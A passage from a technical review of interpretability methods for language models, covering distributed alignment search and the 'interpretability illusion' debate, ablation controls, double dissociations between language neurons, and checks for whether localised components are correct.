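Sparse features did worse than the coordinates they were meant to improve on. On a test of carrying the one in addition, the three methods performed about equally in Gemma, and DAS again performed best in Llama.

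Later results suggest that the problem lies with sparse autoencoders, not with replacing units in general. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space into regions and describes the variation within each. On the same benchmark, this method outperformed the others that learn their features without information about the variable, and often came close to DAS. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), methods that transform activations non-linearly also substantially improved results.

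Arora and colleagues found that earlier work had usually compared sparse features with MLP outputs rather than with the neurons inside the MLPs, which explains some of the features' apparent advantage. When they used these neurons and a better estimate of each one's effect, about 200 were enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement almost perfectly, and ablating them removed it. Circuits of sparse features were no smaller at the same faithfulness. Arora and colleagues didn't test whether ablating the 200 neurons harms other capabilities, so the result shows that neurons can give a compact circuit but not that the circuit is specific to agreement.

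Like a unit, a sparse feature can respond to a property without affecting the output. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov removed features for plural nouns from the subject of a sentence, and the model switched from verbs such as "are" to verbs such as "is". But some of the features that marked plural nouns had no effect on the verb. Features for singular nouns had a weaker effect, and the researchers suggest that the model represents the singular mainly as the absence of a plural. If so, a localiser that selects only components that respond more to singular than to plural nouns would miss most of the mechanism.

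### How a patch can wake a dormant pathway

DAS does well on benchmarks because it can search every direction in a layer. This freedom also lets it find directions that change the output in a way the network itself never does. To patch along a direction *v* of length 1, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

*h*(patched) = *h* + (*v*·*h*(source) − *v*·*h*) *v*

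Here *h* is the activation in the current run and *h*(source) is the activation in the run that supplies the patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by combining two directions that play no part in the normal computation. The disconnected direction differs between the inputs but has no effect on later layers, and the dormant direction would affect the output but never varies.

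They illustrate this with a small network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units, *a* = *x*, *b* = 0 and *c* = *x*, and its output is 2*b* + *c*. Unit *c* does all the work, *a* is disconnected and *b* is dormant. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1:

| Patched part | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
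| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit *c* | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Units *a* and *b* | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between *a* and *b* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch sets the output to 5 without changing *c*. The two runs differ by 4 in *a*, and patching along the diagonal turns half of that difference into a change in *b*, which has a weight of 2 in the output. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal direction stores *x*. But patching both *a* and *b* completely does not change the output.

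Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. Patching along this direction shifted the model's answer as if the layer carried this information. They argue that such directions should be common, because an MLP has many more neurons than outputs. Each MLP here has 3,072 neurons and writes to 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. Activations for almost any two inputs will differ along some of these dimensions, which provides the disconnected half of the direction.

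They extended the argument to fact editing. Patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This could explain how researchers have edited facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

### Illusion or discovery?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the developers of DAS, rejects the word "illusion". It first objects to the test used by Makelov and colleagues, who split a direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they use, and treated the direction as illusory if the second part alone had a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the small network. Unit *c* is the correct answer, but patching only the part of its direction that affects the output gives 1.8 instead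 of 5, so the correct direction also counts as illusory under this test.

Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. Patching along the directions in MLP layers made the model switch to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model does the original task with 91.6% accuracy. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the patch reduced the difference between the two names' logits, and this reduction can be substantial without changing the answer. Where such effects do occur, Wu and colleagues regard them as facts about how networks represent information. In their view, the small network copies its input in two ways at once, as in *x* − *x* + *x*.

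The objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't settle what the diagonal direction is. The last patch produces the activations (3, 2, 1), and patching the correct unit produces (1, 0, 5). No input produces either, since *a* and *c* are always equal in a normal run, so this isn't a reason to dismiss only the last patch. But the last patch also changes *b*, which is always 0 unless someone intervenes. That counts against the diagonal only if *b* is a meaningful part of the network and not just one of many possible axes. There is some reason to think it is in an MLP, where the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, but less in the residual stream.

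A later study, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), avoids the dispute by comparing the effect of a direction with that of the whole activation. It points out that learned directions often have the larger effect, which is odd because the whole activation includes the direction. On one benchmark, the median score of DAS was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. The paper proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the output responds approximately linearly. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation moves the output the opposite way. In the small network, the diagonal between *a* and *b* adds 4 to the output, the perpendicular diagonal subtracts 4, and patching both units changes nothing.

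The training objective determines whether DAS finds such a direction. DAS usually uses a loss that keeps decreasing as the effect grows. Just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, this gave a direction that moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the input. This brought DAS close to that target across 14 models, which indicates that most of the excess came from the method rather than the network.

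This doesn't undermine the *MIB* results in the same way, because a patch there has to produce one particular letter, and pushing harder towards the wrong letter doesn't help. It matters more when researchers rank directions by the size of their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) doesn't select for effect. It divides the activation space into subspaces that vary as independently as possible, and only then patches them. It also patches in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion. Kean and Boix-Adsera's logic subspace is also in the residual stream, and they found it by optimising for a match with the intact model's output, which doesn't reward exceeding that output.

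Patching the whole activation is an easy check because it requires no training and uses the same pairs of inputs. If patching a direction has a much larger effect than patching the activation that includes it, the cause may be a dormant pathway or a training objective that rewards too large an effect. An effect of the right size doesn't show that the direction is specific. If the two inputs also differ in a confound, the whole activation carries that difference, and a direction trained to match the activation's effect may include the confound.

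## How can one check that the right components were found?

A confound, a polysemantic unit or a dormant pathway can lead researchers to select the wrong components, and they can't detect the mistake with the same contrast they used for the selection. They need a measurement they didn't use for the selection, with new inputs, other units, other capabilities, or a different way of scoring or ablating.

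### New inputs

Units look better on the inputs used to select them than on other inputs. Suppose a localiser has ten inputs per condition and none of a model's 131,072 units is related to the capability. A unit's difference between conditions then has a standard error of √(2/10), or about 0.45 standard deviations, and the largest difference for any unit will be about 2 standard deviations by chance. On new inputs, that unit's expected difference is zero.

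Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found a large loss of this kind. They audited several claimed similarities between language models and brains, including neurons that respond to a single concept, such as Paris. They measured selectivity as *d*′, roughly the gap between a neuron's average activation with and without the concept, in standard deviations. In a representative model, *d*′ was about 6 on the inputs used to choose the neurons and about 2 on new ones. For several concepts, it was lower than for made-up pseudo-concepts. Forcing one of these neurons to stay active also degraded the model's text instead of making the model write about the concept.

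New inputs can show that a unit owes its score to luck, but they don't remove a confound that the old inputs also had.

### Random and low-scoring units

Ablating almost any large set of units does some harm, so researchers compare the effect of ablating the selected units with that of ablating others. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), the selected units were 5,228 neurons associated with parts of speech, 1.1% of the model's total. Disabling them changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with about 3.6% when the same number of random neurons was disabled in each layer. So the number of neurons and their layers can't explain the effect. General damage still could, because a model producing gibberish will often predict a verb where it used to predict a noun.

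Matching by layer matters because damage to an early layer affects every layer after it. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6 and asked it to name pictures. Its average accuracy was 20.2% with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last.

A fair comparison set also has activations similar in size to those of the selected set, or at least changes the layer's output by a similar amount when its units are set to zero. Setting a unit to zero changes the output by 50 if its activation is 50, and by 0.5 if it is 0.5. A random draw will usually miss the few units with extreme activations, so setting its units to zero changes the output less than doing the same to a selected set that includes one.

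Some models depend heavily on a few neurons, which *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) calls keystone neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, researchers had to ablate nearly 10% of all neurons at random to match the collapse caused by ablating the much smaller keystone set, with accuracy falling to zero on all four benchmarks. To test whether location or weight size explained the collapse, they also ablated random neurons within each type of weight matrix and neurons with unusually large weights. Ablating a list of units that includes keystone neurons will do much more damage than ablating random units, as seems to have happened with Gemma-2B's language units.

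Removing scattered units can also be a poor control for removing a whole component. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) removed the weights that compute attention keys, which help determine where a head attends, from the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B. The average length of the model's responses fell from 27.4 to 2.9. Removing the same number of weights at random left it at 27.3. But the first lesion disables every head in those layers, while scattered losses may leave each component mostly working, so removing another whole component would be a closer comparison.

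A random sample of units can include relevant ones by accident, so some researchers use low-scoring units as the comparison instead. If ablating these does as much harm as ablating the top-scoring units, the score is a poor measure of importance. The low-scoring units should have scores near zero, not strongly negative scores as in the experiment by Jamaa and colleagues.

### When random units do just as well

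Yang and colleagues also compared random units with selected ones. They added noise to a model's units to try to reproduce the errors of 278 people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Each person had named 175 pictures, and the team sorted the responses into seven categories, such as correct answers, words with a related meaning, and invented words. For each person, the team searched 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion of units and noise level for the one that gave the most similar counts. The model typically matched at least six of the seven categories for 59.4% of people when the noise was in random units, and for 58.3% when it was in units chosen by a localiser.

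Yang and colleagues conclude that the match depends on the three settings and not on which units they perturb, but their comparison could hardly have shown a difference. The noise affected between 10% and 100% of a layer's units. At 100%, the selected and random sets are identical, and at 60%, a random set includes about 60% of the selected units. For five of the six people whose settings the paper lists, the best match came from perturbing at least half of the layer's units.

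The localiser was also weak because it contrasted each picture with the other pictures. The model had to name all of them, so this contrast finds units that distinguish one object from another, whether or not they help to find the word. A control task without naming, such as judging whether two pictures are the same, would have been better. The kind of damage seems to have mattered more than the choice of units. In an earlier comparison with 81 people, noise matched at least six categories for 80.7% of them, while removing the weights did so for 56.2%.

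### Why harm to the target is not enough

Ablating keystone neurons, which the whole model depends on, would ruin its arithmetic along with everything else. To show that units are specific to arithmetic, researchers therefore have to measure at least one other capability. Even then, the result can mislead them if the tasks differ in difficulty. An ablation that does the same general damage everywhere might lower accuracy on a hard task from 70% to 45% but leave accuracy on an easy one at 98%, so the units would look specific to the hard task.

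Damage may spare one ability and not another only because the spared ability is easier. Neuropsychologists guard against this by looking for a double dissociation, in which one patient has lost ability A but kept B, and another has lost B but kept A. If B survived in the first patient only because it is easier, the second patient should not have lost B while keeping A. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) credits this design to Teuber in 1955.

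Applying the same design to a model requires two sets of units and two tasks. The 2026 study asked a language model to name a text's topic and the general pattern it describes, such as a tipping point. When the tipping point's neurons were silenced, the model could still name the topic but not the pattern. Silencing the topic's neurons left it able to name the pattern but not the topic. Silencing at least as many random neurons in every layer had neither effect. Each set had 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model. Most of these neurons contributed to several patterns or topics, so a set can be specific to one function even if its individual neurons are not.

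Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat changes a rubber band after ablating different sets of its neurons. The model lost its grammar but still described the physics correctly when they ablated its language neurons, whereas it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions when they ablated its physical reasoning neurons.

The number of ablated units affects how specific they appear. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on other tasks in its domain and by 1.2 points in other domains. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio fell from about 13 to under 3. A study that tests only one percentage can easily miss this.

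Even ablating matched random units may not show whether the harm is general. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes an ablation that made a model far worse at predicting both text and brain activity. The paper acknowledges that its random control doesn't fully rule out general damage, and recommends a control that causes equal harm instead of one that ablates an equal number of parameters. A researcher would ablate other parameters until the model predicts text just as badly, then test whether its predictions of brain activity suffer as much.

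### Chinese and English in 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for a double dissociation between Chinese and English in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 sentences in each language, 32 for selecting neurons and 12 for testing them. They scored neurons by activation times gradient, set the top-scoring ones to zero and measured the rise in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

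Ablating the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Ablating the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed the full double dissociation. The table shows four of the models. Selectivity is the harm to a set's own language minus the harm to the other language.

| Model | Selectivity of Chinese neurons | Selectivity of English neurons | Sum |
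| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |

The sum is an interaction, like the one in the factorial designs, and it was significantly positive in all 17 models. It can be positive even when one half of the dissociation fails. Suppose that each set does *s* more harm to its own language than to the other, and that any serious damage does an additional *f* to Chinese. Then

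Chinese selectivity = *s* + *f*

English selectivity = *s* − *f*

and *f* cancels in the sum. For Llama-3.1-70B, this gives *s* = 2.3 and *f* = 6.5. On this account, the model does have neurons that matter especially for English, but its Chinese is so fragile that ablating them harms Chinese even more. The figures can't prove this, because *s* may differ between the two sets.

A given rise in loss may not mean the same thing in two languages. Comparing the two ablations on the same language avoids this problem. For example, one can test whether removing the English neurons raises the loss on English more than removing the Chinese neurons does. Han and colleagues made their comparisons in both directions and found significant differences each way for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning.

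Adding a third language to the comparison can also change what the neurons appear to do. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by at most 0.33 under all three scoring methods used to select them. Ablating 232 neurons associated with both Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The audit by Wu and colleagues did not include Japanese, so some of the Chinese neurons it found in the same model may process characters that both languages use.

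### A second scoring method

In nine of the models, Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons by how much their activation differed between the two languages, without using the gradient. With this score, the Chinese and English neurons were selective in seven models each. The paper describes the asymmetry as reversed, but equal counts suggest only that it disappeared. Either way, the finding that Chinese is easier to localise than English depended on the score used to rank neurons.

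The seven-language study found a similar problem with English. Two older methods score a neuron by how often its activation is positive in each language. Ablating the neurons they selected for English had no measurable effect. The study's own method compares the full range of activations, including negative ones, and ablating the neurons it selected raised the loss on English by 1.47. A researcher using only the older methods might have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B has no neurons specific to English.

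Even a single method can return a different list of neurons each time it is run. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined neurons that an earlier study had linked to false answers. The method trains a classifier on all 348,160 MLP neurons of Gemma 3 4B to distinguish questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. A penalty sets most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the neurons with nonzero weights form the list. If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, the penalty tends to keep only one, chosen almost arbitrarily.

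The method often seems to have selected one neuron and left out a similar one. Of 22 neurons selected on three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with some neuron that was left out. When the team resampled the training data and repeated the selection, the overlap between lists, measured as the shared neurons as a fraction of all the neurons on either list, averaged 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the question set. For two lists of ten, an overlap of 0.47 means about six neurons in common. A different penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons, recovered at most a quarter of the original list.

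The neurons carry information about errors. A classifier trained on general web questions scored 0.81 on biomedical ones, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The lists for these two question sets had no neurons in common, so the signal is probably spread over many neurons that can substitute for one another, with each list a small sample of them.

The evidence that these neurons cause false answers is weaker. Setting nine of them to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while ablating random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compared the ablated model with the intact one, not with the random ablation, which scored only one point higher. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If the neurons controlled hallucination, suppressing and amplifying them should probably have had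 opposite effects. Since both lowered accuracy, the cause looks more like a general disturbance, which Cavus and colleagues say they can't exclude because they did not test other capabilities.

### The case for and against zeros

Wu and colleagues set activations to zero, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did with their language units. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle object to this practice in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Activations are seldom zero, so zeroing them can put a model into a state it never normally enters, and some of the harm may be unrelated to the unit's role.

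They argue that this could explain the results for the language units if the localiser selected outliers. Outlier units can have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and even storing these values less precisely can be disastrous for a model. Replacing the selected units' activations with their averages would test this explanation directly.

Replacement values from another input avoid abnormal activations, but they can hide the harm that removing a neuron would do. Han and colleagues' main ablation took values from the other prompt in each pair. A neuron with the same value for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 therefore stayed unchanged, even if it was necessary for every sum. The small accuracy losses in other domains might have meant only that the neurons didn't vary within those domains' pairs. Averages and zeros don't depend on the pair, so the team repeated the test with both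 in Qwen2.5-32B. In each cell below, the first number is the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain, and the second is the loss in other domains.

| Neurons ablated | Value from other prompt | Average | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
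| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The neurons remained specific under all three ablations, but the amount of harm varied greatly. Values from the other prompt did the most harm because they push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas an average only removes information. Zeros were not unusually destructive in this model. The objection that ablation puts the model in an abnormal state is weaker when only the target capability suffers, because such a state should usually harm many capabilities. The objection applies fully to the language units, because the models produced broken text after the ablation.

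Setting a unit's activation to zero also has an advantage over using a matched replacement, because removing everything the unit contributes can reveal that it is polysemantic. According to the seven-language study, zero is a natural choice for methods that count a neuron as active only when its activation is positive. The study's own method compares whole distributions, so it instead replaces activations with their average over the other languages.

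### Necessary and sufficient

The other objection by Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle applies to any kind of ablation. If a capability depends on a chain of ten components, ablating one of them can destroy it, and a researcher who stops there will miss the other nine. Losing the capability shows only that the ablated components include something necessary. To test whether they are sufficient, the researcher has to keep them and ablate everything else, as in the test of a circuit's faithfulness.

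Hanna and colleagues did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were formal, meaning they concerned the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement or the plural of an invented noun. The other five were functional, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which object is in which box. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuit for subject-verb agreement had, on average, 0.71% of the model's connections.

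If a single network handled language, the formal circuits should overlap strongly with one another. Their median overlap was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between functional circuits and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Running one task's circuit on another task separated the groups better. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but across the two groups it was only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping tasks by which circuits could perform them put all the formal tasks together. Still, a faithfulness of 0.11 means the circuit retains only 11% of the model's performance, so it does another formal task very badly. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or single neurons.

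Han and colleagues found a sharper division, with an overlap of 9.9% between language tasks and 1.0% between language and other domains. The length of their neuron lists may partly explain this. Across their four domains, tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains when the lists held the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as much when they held the top 5%. A circuit that has to keep 85% of performance must include components that almost any task needs, and all of Hanna and colleagues' circuits included every MLP block. A short list of the most important neurons can omit such shared components.

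### What the checks cost and what they miss

Most of these checks take much less computation than finding the components. Testing on new inputs and resampling add little, and comparing with random units takes one more round of testing for each draw. Testing other capabilities takes longer because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tasks. Han and colleagues tested 2,070 pairs. Scores that use gradients need more memory, and Wu and colleagues had to change how they computed them for models with 14 billion parameters or more. Testing sufficiency takes the most computation, because testing each connection separately requires one run of the model per connection. Hanna and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead, but were still limited to models of about 8 billion parameters.

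The checks detect different faults:

| Check | Can expose | Cannot expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New inputs of the same kind | Units selected by chance | A confound that the new inputs repeat |
| Matched random units | Harm that any similar ablation would cause | Units that every task needs |
| Low-scoring units | A score unrelated to importance | A confound that affects the output |
| Other capabilities | Units with several functions | Functions that nobody tests |
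| Second scoring method | A result that depends on the score | A confound in the inputs that both scores use |
| Second kind of ablation | Harm from abnormal activations, or harm that a matched value hides | Missing components |
| Ablating everything else | Missing components | Components with the same activation on target and control |

Confounds are the hardest fault to find because most of the checks reuse the original inputs. Running the whole procedure on a model that lacks the capability can reveal confounds, since whatever it finds there must come from something else. Han and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, which got both prompts right in 77% of language pairs but in less than 10% of reasoning pairs. Tasks within a reasoning domain share vocabulary that GPT-2 can represent, such as words for feelings or materials. If vocabulary had produced the separate groups of neurons for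 formal, physical and social reasoning, GPT-2 should have had them too. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning. Vocabulary is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a larger model may pick up regularities in the prompts that GPT-2 misses. Researchers would have to write new controls that share those regularities with the targets to rule them out.
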